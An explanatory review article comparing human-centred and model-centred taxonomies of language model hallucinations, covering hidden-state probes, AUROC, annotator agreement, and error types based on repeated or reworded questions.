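# Human-centred and model-centred taxonomies of language model errors

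## Two ways of sorting a model's mistakes

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast body of writing to continue text. It answers a question by producing one plausible fragment after another, and some of its answers are wrong. Researchers have drawn up many sets of categories, or taxonomies, for these errors, which fall into two broad families. A human-centred taxonomy defines its categories by how people judge an output against a source, a fact, an instruction or their own expectations. A model-centred taxonomy is meant to reflect either the model's behaviour over repeated questions or the computation that produced the answer. It is still unclear how far the two families agree. This matters in practice because people who look for the causes of errors usually start from an existing list of error types.

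In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) collected 30 answers from one model to a trivia question whose correct answer is Blaenavon, a town in south-east Wales. The model answered "Caerleon", another Welsh town, 29 times and "Blaenavon" once.

A reader can classify "Caerleon" as a factual error by checking an encyclopaedia. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this kind of error a factuality hallucination, in which the output conflicts with real-world facts. It uses "faithfulness hallucination" for output that departs from the user's instruction or from text the user supplied. Labelling "Caerleon" a factuality hallucination requires only one answer and one reference, so the label would stay the same if the model had named thirty different towns.

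*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) separates stubborn hallucinations, where a model converges on the same false answer over many attempts, from transient ones, where the answers vary. An error that produces "Caerleon" 29 times in thirty looks stubborn. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) treat a single correct answer, obtained by rewording the question or changing how the model picks its words, as enough to show that the model can reach the fact. If the lone "Blaenavon" appeared under one of their test conditions, they would call the error a "semantic illusion" rather than a "confabulation", their term for an error that no rewording corrects. Two researchers who both look only at behaviour could therefore describe the same thirty answers differently.

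None of this shows how the model arrived at Caerleon. It may have produced the name because the training text ties it closely to the words of the question, or it may have had no such link and produced a name that merely suits a question about Wales. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, by Cheang, Chan and colleagues, bases its categories on a similar distinction, but thirty printed answers are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

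### The argument for starting from the model

Orgad and colleagues call the existing categories human-centric, and they object to them. (They use "hallucination" for any error at all, including bias and failed reasoning.) Their objection, in a paper that Orgad and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, comes down to three steps:

1. Current categories rest on people's interpretation of a model's output.
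2. Categories made in that way need not match how the model encodes its errors.
3. Reaching the root causes of errors takes categories that do match.

They therefore conclude that researchers should study errors from the model's side. A critic can accept any one of these steps and reject the others, and each step needs its own kind of evidence.

The definitions mostly settle whether current categories rest on interpretation. The 2023 survey defines an intrinsic hallucination as output that conflicts with the source text, and an extrinsic one as output that the source cannot confirm. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents an instrument for measuring how reliable users find a model, notes that published taxonomies define every category by the relation between an output and a reference. It objects that these taxonomies leave out the reader, which is nearly the opposite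 of Orgad and colleagues' complaint. A hedged error that a user discounts gets the same label as a confident one that a user acts on. Since the categories only compare output with a reference, "interpretation" seems too strong a word, as checking a town's name against an encyclopaedia takes little subjective judgement. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that the definitions mention nothing inside the model, which is true of these.

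The step about mismatch is harder to assess. Categories drawn from a model's outputs need not match anything in its computation, but they might, and the argument has force only if the mismatch is real and large. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, similarly hold that humans and machines have differing concepts, and propose new words to bridge them, but they offer this difference as a premise rather than a finding. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, distinguish the failures that a benchmark records, the labels that researchers choose for grouping them, and the latent failure modes that the labels approximate. Published counts of error types are counts of labels, and according to the paper, nobody has independently measured how faithfully labels track modes. Experiments can partly test for a mismatch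 by checking whether human categories leave a recognisable trace inside the model, or whether a detector fitted to one collection of errors still works on another, as Orgad and colleagues did.

One way to test whether categories taken from inside the model identify root causes is to see whether they lead to better fixes than categories taken from the text. The work that Arbuzov and colleagues review gives some reason to doubt that they do. Connecting a model to an external Python interpreter removes errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and date calculation all at once, and engineers can do this without knowing how the model encodes sums. Useful fixes therefore do not always require internal categories, though explaining why the model got the sums wrong seems to require looking inside it.

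Many researchers want categories that can't be assigned by looking at a single output. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors of papers on hallucination, and 19 ranked knowledge availability, meaning whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it, as the most important dimension of the subject. *HACK* (2025) notes that categories based on a model's internal states have had less attention, and proposes categories based on the model's knowledge and certainty.

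### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; a rare name like Blaenavon usually takes several. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list, partly by drawing in information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. In the standard layout, described in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a prompt of *T* tokens yields a table at each layer with *T* rows, one per token, and as many columns as the hidden state has numbers. The count starts at layer 0, before any revision, so a text of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers produces 20 × 33 = 660 hidden states. Anyone who wants to extract information from them has to choose which tokens and layers to examine.

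The model computes a probability for every possible next token from its final layer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer, apart from numerical noise. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are chosen. Repeating an unchanged question is therefore informative only under sampling. Under greedy decoding, all thirty answers about the Welsh town would have been identical, and the single answer "Blaenavon" would not have appeared.

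A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from hidden states. The model's own weights stay fixed. In the simplest and commonest form, a linear probe, the score for a hidden state *h* is

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where training fits the weights *w* and the offset *b*, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe has no access to an encyclopaedia. If it can tell right answers from wrong ones that it never saw in training, then something in the hidden states differs between the two groups.

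The usual measure of success is AUROC, which some papers write as AUC. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one:

AUROC = P(score of a positive case > score of a negative case),

with ties counting one half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.0. The figure is not a percentage of correct verdicts. A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 puts 85 of every 100 such pairs in the right order, and someone still has to pick the score at which to raise an alarm.

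### An error detector as an example

To build their probe, Orgad and colleagues put questions with known answers to a model and let it respond freely under greedy decoding. They compared each response with the reference answer, for most datasets by an automatic matching rule, and labelled it 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. They then trained a linear classifier to predict this label from the model's hidden state at a chosen token and layer. Although the probe uses the model's hidden states, its training labels come from the kind of outside comparison that defines a human-centred category.

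Orgad and colleagues' main improvement was to read the exact answer tokens, which are the tokens that alter the answer's correctness when changed. Earlier detectors commonly read the last token of the response, but a model seldom gives only the answer. In an example from *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the response to a question about the capital of South Carolina names Columbia and then discusses government, culture and universities. Only "Columbia" matters for correctness. A second language model finds the exact answer tokens in the response. Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o for this kind of extraction in their own study, checked the results by hand, and found them correct for 96.62% of exact answer tokens.

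The position made a large difference for Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. Mistral-7b-instruct is an open model with about 7 billion parameters, the numbers set during training.

| Where the probe reads the hidden state | What the model has processed by then | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | The question only | 0.76 |
| Exact answer token | The question and the core of the answer | 0.85 |
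| Last token of the response | Everything | 0.71 |

Moving from the last token to the exact answer token cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 29% to 15%. At the end of the question, before the model has produced any answer, the score is 0.76. That score must come from the question, presumably from how well the training text covered the topic. Much of what people call a model's internal signal of error may therefore be a prediction that the model will fail on this kind of question, which can succeed even if nothing about "Caerleon" itself marks it as false.

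On other models, Orgad and colleagues found much smaller advantages for the exact answer token. Short factual answers also suit the method, because the whole answer may be one name. *DRIFT* (2026) tested a detector with Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark whose answers involve several steps of reasoning. Detection improved steadily as the detector received more of the response, gaining 4.9 points of AUROC between the first 5% of the answer tokens and the whole answer. This suggests that the signal builds up over the text and that no single token contains all of it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* allows for the same possibility by testing an average over all tokens as well as the final token.

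All these models are far smaller than today's leading systems, which outsiders mostly cannot probe because their developers keep the weights private. There is some evidence from larger open models. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained probes on nine models that write out their reasoning before answering, and reached an AUROC above 0.9 on five of them, including 0.977 at 72 billion parameters. Scores did not rise steadily with size. They dipped to 0.669 at 7 billion and 0.762 at 14 billion, which the paper attributes to differences in training. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the probe of hidden states detected errors better than a method that generates five answers and checks whether they agree, scoring 0.953 against 0.823 on 200 held-out problems.

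A probe's success doesn't establish whether the model uses the information when it writes. The subtitle of *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes its signal as "diagnostic, not causal". Researchers test for causation with causal interventions, which change or block part of the computation to see whether the result changes. Luo and colleagues used one called attention knockout. They set to zero the attention from later tokens to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", in every layer up to the one that the probe reads. The probe's classification flipped for some answers, while its output hardly changed for others. Blocking randomly chosen words of the question had a negligible effect, so disruption alone did not cause the flips.

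In a second intervention, token patching, Luo and colleagues replaced the key words of one question with those of another. The probe's verdicts that had depended on the question flipped much more often than the rest. They infer that the truthfulness signal has two sources, one in the flow of information from question to answer and one in the answer alone. The experiments trace what causes the probe's verdicts, but they don't explain why the model wrote a false answer.

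### Behavioural and internal taxonomies

The term "model-centric" has referred to two different things. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the same project, applies it to the whole approach, which includes both the probe that reads hidden states and a set of error types. Those types are defined by the distribution of a model's answers to the same question, not by its hidden states. The 2024 paper is more careful and describes the types as extrinsic and based on behaviour.

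It is better to use separate names for two kinds of model-centred taxonomy. A behavioural taxonomy defines its categories only by the model's answers to repeated or reworded questions. Anyone who can send questions to the model can apply it, even if the developer keeps the weights secret. An internal taxonomy defines its categories by the model's hidden states or computations, and applying it requires access to them. Both kinds are model-centred because they describe a particular model and not just a piece of text, so the same false sentence can belong to different categories when different models produce it.

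Behavioural categories also depend on the test. Kim and colleagues describe their labels as "diagnostics, not intrinsic model properties". If researchers try more rewordings of a question, the same model may answer one correctly, which moves the question from confabulation to semantic illusion. Further rewordings cannot move it back.

Orgad and colleagues' worry about human-centred categories therefore applies to behavioural ones too. Errors that recur equally often may come from different computations, and a single computation may produce errors that recur at different rates. Orgad and colleagues report that a probe can predict their behavioural types from hidden states. This links the two levels, but it doesn't show that the types reflect the model's internal organisation. A probe can also predict whether an answer agrees with a reference list of trivia answers, and that list is not a product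 of the model's internal organisation.

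## Categories based on human judgement of the output

People judge a model's output against a standard, such as a list of trivia answers. Anyone who builds a human-centred taxonomy has to choose a standard, define the ways an output can fall short of it, have annotators apply the definitions, and measure how often the annotators agree. None of these steps depends on how the model works, so two teams can classify the same answers differently while each follows its own rules correctly.

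### Choosing a reference

In *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks define hallucination, Belikova and Rykov (2026) say that, in general terms, an annotator compares an output with the input and some evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports a statement in the output, contradicts it or leaves it undetermined. The evidence may be a document the user supplied, passages that a search system retrieved, or facts about the world at a particular date. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat hallucination as a property of the input, output and evidence together, and not of the model. If the evidence changes, the same sentence can change from an error to a correct answer.

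The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations dates from a time when researchers mostly used "hallucination" for output that departed from a source text. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that says the agency rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the article. A summary that adds the manufacturer's name, which the article never gave, contains an extrinsic hallucination in the original sense, even if the name is correct.

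"Extrinsic" has since acquired a second meaning. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, use it for output that the model's training data does not support, and they credit this definition to a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues. Kim and colleagues cite the same survey for the older definition, under which extrinsic output introduces information that nobody can verify. The manufacturer's correct name could be extrinsic in the old sense and acceptable in the new one. The new sense is also hard to apply, since developers seldom publish their training data. Hajji and colleagues therefore assume that modern models have trained on all of Wikipedia and count a wrong answer on any subject it covers as extrinsic, which still means comparing the output with a text outside the model.

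The other standard pair of categories, factuality and faithfulness, separates errors by which reference the output fails to match. Many schemes also count an output that contradicts itself as a faithfulness error.

### A scheme with eleven categories

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, divide these two broad classes into 11 categories, which they assembled from earlier research.

| Group | Category | What is wrong with the output |
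|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: instruction | Task type inconsistency | It performs a different kind of task |
| | Task requirement inconsistency | It breaks a requirement such as length, format or tone |
| Faithfulness: input | Contradiction with input content | It conflicts with the supplied text |
| | Baseless information | It adds unsupported claims where the task calls for strict adherence to the text |
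| | Information omission | It leaves out details that the task requires |
| Faithfulness: the output itself | Contradiction within output content | It contradicts itself or reasons badly |
| | Structural incoherence | It repeats itself or strings together disjointed statements |
| Factuality: contradiction | Factual recall error | It gets a single fact wrong |
| | Factual inference error | It muddles facts, for example by confusing people or periods |
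| Factuality: fabrication | Fabricated entity | It invents a person, object or concept |
| | Fictional attribution | It makes unverifiable claims about something real |

Annotators can apply most of these definitions by comparing the output with its reference. For example, "Caerleon", the wrong Welsh town, would be a factual recall error. This category is a partial exception to the rule that human-centred definitions mention nothing inside the model, because its full definition includes a cause, the model's inability to recall or access the relevant knowledge. Annotators who see only the text can confirm that the town is wrong, but not that a failure of recall produced the error.

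The way Xu and colleagues made their examples shows how little that causal wording adds. They had the language model GPT-4o insert an error of a chosen type into each correct output from tasks such as summarising, answering questions and solving mathematical problems, producing about 90,000 flawed outputs for training detectors. GPT-4o wrote each "recall error" because it was told to, so these examples involve no failure of recall. A detector trained on them learns what wrong facts look like in text, but not what happens when a model can't recall the right ones.

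### The founding year of Google

Hajji and colleagues give an example in which a document in the prompt wrongly says that Google was founded in 2001, and the model answers 1998, the true year. They call the answer an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the input. In the scheme of Xu and colleagues, it is a contradiction with input content. Someone checking the answer against an encyclopaedia would find no error. If the model had answered 2001, the answer would have been faithful to the document but factually wrong.

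Hajji and colleagues argue that this case exposes a flaw in the split between factuality and faithfulness, because the split counts any true answer as faithful. The published definitions do not support this reading. Xu and colleagues define faithfulness errors without reference to external facts, and Belikova and Rykov state that content can be true yet unsupported by its source. The example shows that whether an answer is true and whether it follows the text are separate questions, and a scheme has a problem only when it combines them in a single judgement.

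The answer a user wants depends on the request. If the user asks what year the document gives, 1998 is wrong. If the user pastes in an article and asks when Google began, 1998 is probably more useful, ideally with a warning that the article disagrees. Xu and colleagues allow for such differences by deciding which categories can apply to each kind of task. For example, baseless information is not an error in a task that asks for new information.

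Some tests also include conflicts of this kind by design. Hajji and colleagues use a subset of the FaithEval benchmark in which the passages contradict real-world knowledge and the model has to follow the passage. Recalling the true fact is therefore labelled "wrong" on this subset, but "correct" on TriviaQA, which has no misleading passage. Probes trained on these two sets of labels would learn to classify much the same behaviour in opposite ways. If a probe trained on one dataset then failed on the other, the conflicting labels could explain the failure, whatever the model's hidden states contain.

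### How researchers define hallucination

Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text with "hallucination" in their titles, all published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They placed each paper under one of four definitions. The last column below shows the result of applying each definition literally to the Google answer.

| Definition of hallucination | Share of papers | Is "1998" a hallucination? |
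|---|---|---|
| Confident, factually incorrect output | 35% | No |
| Any factually incorrect output | 40% | No |
| Output unfaithful to the supplied context | 21% | Yes |
| Output that is inconsistent within one response | 4% | No |

About four in five papers therefore define the term in a way that excludes the answer. The papers also disagree about uncertainty, with only 23% treating hallucination detection as a different task from estimating a model's uncertainty. Of the 24 first authors Kim and colleagues surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish the two, but only four said their own work did so.

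The field does not seem to be converging on a definition of hallucination. Kim and colleagues cite an audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2024), which found that the proportion of papers that define the term explicitly had fallen steadily since 2021. In the same work, 40.46% of researchers preferred the word "fabrication". Hallucination rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers counted the same thing.

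When asked which dimensions matter most, 79.2% of the same authors chose knowledge availability and 75.0% chose causal origin, which is whether an error arises from the training data or from the process of generating the answer. The top two differ by a single respondent. Respondents could choose any number of dimensions, so these figures show how often they chose each one, not how they ranked them. They chose task type and kind of input least often, with between 8.3% and 16.7%.

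Twenty-four authors are a small sample, but they answered before seeing the taxonomy that Kim and colleagues propose, and their preferences differ sharply from the definitions in the audit. All four definitions describe a visible feature of the output or its relation to a reference, and none refers to what the model knows or why it erred. However, the audit offered no option for a definition by cause, so it could not have found one. Researchers who publish on hallucination appear to want categories that explain errors, but mostly use descriptive ones. The 24 authors' answers fit Orgad and colleagues' complaint about human-centric categories, but do not show that anyone has found the right causal categories.

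### Whether annotators agree

If the categories were merely matters of taste, annotators would often disagree about them. Raw percentages of agreement can mislead, because two people will sometimes agree by luck. Suppose each of them marks 90% of items as correct, at random. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the items without having read any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

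A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The random annotators above would score 0.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) reports annotator agreement on errors in step-by-step reasoning. Annotators read source passages, a question and a model's written reasoning, then marked each step as faithful or unfaithful to the passages. They also assigned each unfaithful step to one of four error categories. Logic questions had a different set of four categories from questions that require combining facts. Two pairs of annotators labelled 2,044 steps in total. Kappa was 0.82 for whether a step was faithful and 0.75 for the error category.

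These figures are high for judgements about meaning, especially since Pham and colleagues picked cases on which three language models had disagreed. Other features of the study probably helped the annotators. They had trained on the taxonomy beforehand, and each pair first decided whether a piece of reasoning suited the task. Pham and colleagues also left out exam questions whose answers did not follow from the passage alone, which removed many of the cases where "faithful" has no clear meaning.

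The 80.56% agreement that Xu and colleagues report sounds similar but measures something else. Their annotators, who were the paper's own authors, judged whether an error that GPT-4o had inserted fitted its intended type and met some further criteria. They did not choose among the 11 categories. 66.37% of the examples passed. If that share counts the examples that both annotators accepted, and the two accepted about equally often, kappa is roughly 0.47. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that deciding whether an error belongs to a fine-grained type is harder than the raw percentage implies.

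People who agree that an answer contains an error may still disagree about which words are wrong. In a sentence giving 1998 as Google's founding year, one annotator might mark only the number and another the whole claim. Belikova and Rykov measured this disagreement on 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset that keeps every annotator's markings. In 22.3% of the pairs of differing markings, one marking lay inside the other. They also scored each annotator against the majority of the others with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and surplus material. The average was 0.288 when the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.653 when any shared characters earned credit. This disagreement also affects probes that read individual tokens, because someone has to decide which tokens are wrong.

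In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied how people decide on error categories, whereas the studies described so far give annotators a finished list. Two scientists put 68 questions about their own papers to a system built on Mixtral, an open model, and commented on the answers. The scientists and a developer of language systems then described the errors in their own words. Of the 49 descriptions, 20 were common to both sides, 14 came only from the developer and 15 only from the scientists. For one answer about tests of a microphone array, the developer noted missing detail, while the scientist also noticed that the answer had the order of the tests wrong.

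The group reduced its descriptions to seven categories containing 20 kinds of error, and ten more scientists tried them out on answers about their own work. These scientists first described the errors without a checklist. All ten noticed misinterpretations of their papers, but only one noticed invented citation details, and that was because the error involved the scientist's own name. Many more found such errors once they had a checklist (eight according to the paper's table, though its text lists only five). Wrong authors and page numbers are objective errors, yet experts overlooked them until a category prompted them to check. Human-centred categories therefore affect which errors are recorded, and a count based on free comments would have made invented citations look rare.

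### Categories written by language models

Language models can now do much of this work. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic method, ErrorMap, and the general taxonomy it produced, ErrorAtlas. For each wrong answer, an analysing model receives the question, any reference answer and any correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs, checks the wrong answer against that list and gives the first major error a short label. The method then groups the labels into categories and assigns every error to one of them.

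The method yielded 17 categories when applied to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The most common were logical reasoning errors, missing required elements and computation errors. On three benchmarks whose difficulty is meant to come from reasoning, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning, which a benchmark score doesn't show. These errors came from slips such as miscounting or leaving out a required element.

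Ashury-Tahan and colleagues call their analysis "model-oriented" because it examines the model's answers as well as the difficulty of the questions. In the terms used here, it is still human-centred. The analysing model reads only text, so if two models with entirely different internal workings gave the same wrong answer, it would have no basis for labelling them differently. They note that the correct answers supplied for comparison help to contrast good and bad outputs "rather than diagnose root causes". The label "computation error" therefore describes a wrong number in the output, regardless of the internal process that produced it.

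The checks on ErrorAtlas don't examine the model's internals either. A second language model chose between each error's assigned category and a random alternative, and it picked the assigned one 92% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a random alternative is often easy to reject, so the result is weak evidence that similar categories are distinct. ErrorAtlas also has no category for contradicting a supplied text. In the Google example, if a benchmark listed 2001 as the right answer, the analysing model would have to label "1998" as something like "factual error", even though 1998 is factually correct.

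Pham and colleagues derived the categories for GRACE from criticisms of models' reasoning. A language model, given no list of error types, criticised reasoning steps by ten models and flagged more than 30,000 steps as unfaithful. A second network converted each criticism into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar lists into 138 clusters, leaving out 14% of the criticisms. Pham and colleagues merged the clusters by hand into eight categories, four for each kind of question.

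The internal numbers this procedure uses come from the network that encoded the criticisms, not from the models that made the errors. Two errors fall in the same cluster when the critic describes them in similar terms. Every category appears across all ten source models, which Pham and colleagues take as a sign that the categories capture general failures. That may be right, but a single critic wrote all the descriptions, and its habits of wording would produce some uniformity anyway. Pham and colleagues also distinguish a step's faithfulness to its source, which GRACE measures, from its faithfulness to the process by which the model reached its decision, and a step can have either one without the other.

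Such categories can still be useful. When Pham and colleagues asked Gemma-4-31B, an open model, to find unfaithful steps, adding the list of error types to its prompt raised its F1 score from 68.8 to 77.5 out of 100. Qwen3.5-27B, which had also written the original criticisms, improved from 68.7 to 74.6. The list seems to have helped these models much as the checklist helped the scientists, by specifying what to look for.

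### How much depends on the judge

Human-centred categories are only partly subjective. An output that gives a date as 1998 contradicts a document that gives it as 2001, whoever is judging, and the agreement on GRACE shows that trained people can apply even quite demanding definitions consistently. Judgement plays a larger part in choosing the reference, deciding how finely to divide the errors and marking where an error begins, but once people have written down rules for these choices, others can follow them.

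Severity and plausibility concern an error's effect on people. A 2023 scheme by Rawte and colleagues, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe, grades hallucinations as mild, moderate or alarming. The same wrong founding year might be mild in a pub quiz and alarming in a legal filing. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, the system expanded the abbreviation BVI as "Boundary Value Problem", when in the paper it stood for "Blade Vortex Interaction", a source of aircraft noise. Anyone with the paper can confirm the mistake, but its plausibility depends on the reader. An outsider might well accept it, while a specialist in aircraft noise would not. Martin-Boyle and colleagues dropped "misleading" from their list of errors because many kinds of error can mislead. They treated it as an effect of errors rather than a type of error.

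The agreement figures from GRACE and HAD do not cover severity or plausibility, so the case for treating these as more subjective rests on what the words mean, not on measurements. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by redefining plausibility. They argue that nearly everything a current model writes is fluent, so surface plausibility is useless for distinguishing outputs. They instead ask whether the response openly expresses uncertainty, which an annotator can check from the text alone. However, a bare "1998" then counts as confident because it contains no hedge, even if the model gave another year almost the same probability.

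## Categories based on repeated answers to the same question

A single answer, such as "1998", doesn't show whether the model would give the same answer again. One way to find out is to repeat the question and count the answers. Orgad and colleagues defined their error types this way in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They sampled 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and recorded the number of different answers, how often the correct answer appeared, and how often the most common wrong answer appeared.

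| Type | Rule for the 30 answers | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| A: refuses to answer | The model declines at least 15 times | |
| B: consistently correct | The correct answer appears at least 15 times | B1: every time; B2: most of the time |
| C: consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer appears at least 15 times | C1: the correct answer never appears; C2: it appears at least once |
| D: two competing answers | The correct answer and a wrong one each appear at least 5 times, and their counts differ by 5 or less | |
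| E: many answers | More than 10 different answers appear | E1: the correct answer never appears; E2: it appears at least once |

The list of errors includes Type B because the types describe questions, and a model that usually answers a question correctly may still get it wrong on a particular attempt. With greedy decoding, Mistral-7b-instruct answered about 12% of the B2 questions in TriviaQA incorrectly, even though most of its sampled answers were right. The five types together cover 96% of that model's errors on TriviaQA.

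Orgad and colleagues chose to sample 30 answers per question because the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose with more samples and levelled off at around 30. They also found that lower temperatures generally produced less truthful answers across repeated trials.

### Working through the thresholds

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 18 times, the correct answer 4 times, and 8 other answers once each. The question is type C2 because the wrong answer passes the threshold of 15 and the correct answer also appears. It is not type E because the samples contain exactly 10 different answers, and type E requires more than 10.

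If the model instead gives the correct answer 12 times, one wrong answer 11 times, and other answers in the remaining 7 samples, neither leading answer reaches 15. Their counts differ by only 1, so the question is type D.

A question can also belong to more than one type. If one wrong answer appears 16 times and the other 14 samples contain 11 further answers, the question meets the rules for both C and E. Orgad and colleagues allowed this deliberately because they thought a single label would hide part of the pattern. Their own example of type D meets the published thresholds for three types: consistently correct, consistently incorrect and two competing answers. They asked Mistral-7b-instruct which letter appears in none of the names of the 50 American states, and it gave the correct answer, "Q", 15 times and "X" 15 times.

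Other questions don't fit any type. If a model gives one wrong answer 10 times, the correct answer 4 times, and 8 other answers twice each, every count falls short of its threshold. Such cases presumably make up the 4% that the types don't cover.

### How well probes predict the types

Orgad and colleagues then tested whether hidden states contain information about the types. They had the model answer each question once with greedy decoding, took the hidden states from that answer, and trained a probe to separate one type from the others. The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA. For comparison, the last row gives the score of an ordinary error detector that reads the last exact answer token.

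| What the probe predicts | Mistral-7b | Mistral-7b-instruct | Llama3-8b | Llama3-8b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuses to answer | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| B: consistently correct | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| C: consistently incorrect | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| D: two competing answers | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| E: many answers | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Whether the answer is correct | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

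Orgad and colleagues conclude that hidden states encode detailed information about error types as well as correctness. The scores for types C and D are well above chance, but the pattern across the table may have a simpler explanation. A probe that picked up only correctness and uncertainty would do well on types B and E. Type B is nearly equivalent to correctness, and the probe predicts it about as well as the ordinary detector predicts whether an answer is right. Type E is nearly equivalent to uncertainty, since a model that gives more than 10 different answers must spread its probability widely.

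A measure of confidence alone could also reach the scores for type C. If the hidden states contained only such a measure, and it was highest for B, lower for C and lowest for E, it would perfectly separate B from the other types, and E as well. In a set with 60 questions of type B, 20 of type C and 20 of type E, a probe that treated low confidence as a sign of type C would rank the C questions correctly against the 60 B questions and wrongly against the 20 E questions. Its AUROC for type C would be 60/80, or 0.75. In practice the types would overlap and the score would be lower. The observed scores of 0.59 to 0.67 therefore need not reflect anything specific to consistently wrong answers. Ruling this out would require comparing the probe with a baseline that uses only token probabilities and a correctness score, and Orgad and colleagues do not report that comparison for the types.

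Probes did much better on type C in Winobias, a dataset in which the model decides which of two people a pronoun refers to. The AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.90, almost the same as for type B, and on Mistral-7b both were 0.83. One would expect this from a task with two possible answers, because a model that isn't consistently correct is usually consistently incorrect, so a probe that detects one detects the other. On a set of arithmetic problems, the scores for type C were also high for three of the four models, from 0.85 to 0.91. Those problems produce many different answers, so this explanation only partly applies to them.

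### Errors that the model repeats every time

The low scores for type C fit other evidence that repeated errors are hard to detect. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. For each question a model got wrong under greedy decoding, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. They then built one test set with self-consistent errors and another with inconsistent errors, matched in their numbers of wrong and correct answers.

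Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and flags a likely error when the answers vary widely. Across four models and two datasets, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The lowest figures are worse than guessing because some correct answers vary between samples and self-consistent errors never do, so the method rates those errors as more likely to be correct. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested probes of the model's own hidden states on the same dataset, the probes scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones.

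These results are evidence that probes detect more than uncertainty. Where the spread of answers gave no useful signal, the hidden states still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, so correctness and uncertainty seem to leave at least partly different traces. It is unclear whether the hidden states also contain a separate trace of the error type. The five types are combinations of how often the model is right and how widely its answers spread, so a probe could predict them from those two quantities alone.

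Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this trend continues in today's much larger systems, repeating a question will expose a smaller share of their errors. Few self-consistent errors seem to be misconceptions that all models share. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

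A second model can therefore help detect self-consistent errors. For those that Qwen2.5-7B made on science questions, a probe of its own hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.825. When Tan and colleagues gave the same answers to Llama3.1-70B and probed that model's hidden states instead, the AUROC was 0.874. Combining the two raised it only slightly, to 0.879. The larger model probably contained better information about the subject, so the improvement is only weak evidence of how the smaller one encoded its mistakes.

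### Rewording the question

Repeating a question word for word cannot show whether the model would answer a different wording correctly. The re-elicitation test that Kim and colleagues propose covers rewordings as well. It starts with a question *Q* that the model answers wrongly under an original prompt *c₀*. A set of test conditions *V(Q)* combines paraphrases of the question, different instructions and different decoding settings, none of which may add a hint. The label then depends on the responses across *c₀* and all of *V(Q)*:

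- Semantic illusion: there is a condition *c* under which the response is correct.
- Expressed uncertainty: no response is correct, and there is a condition *c* under which the model says that it is unsure or does not know.
- Confabulation: no response is correct, and none expresses uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues use "hallucination" only for semantic illusions and confabulations. They exclude errors that a model expresses with uncertainty, because the uncertainty warns the reader. Unlike a type C error, a confabulation need not be the same wrong answer each time.

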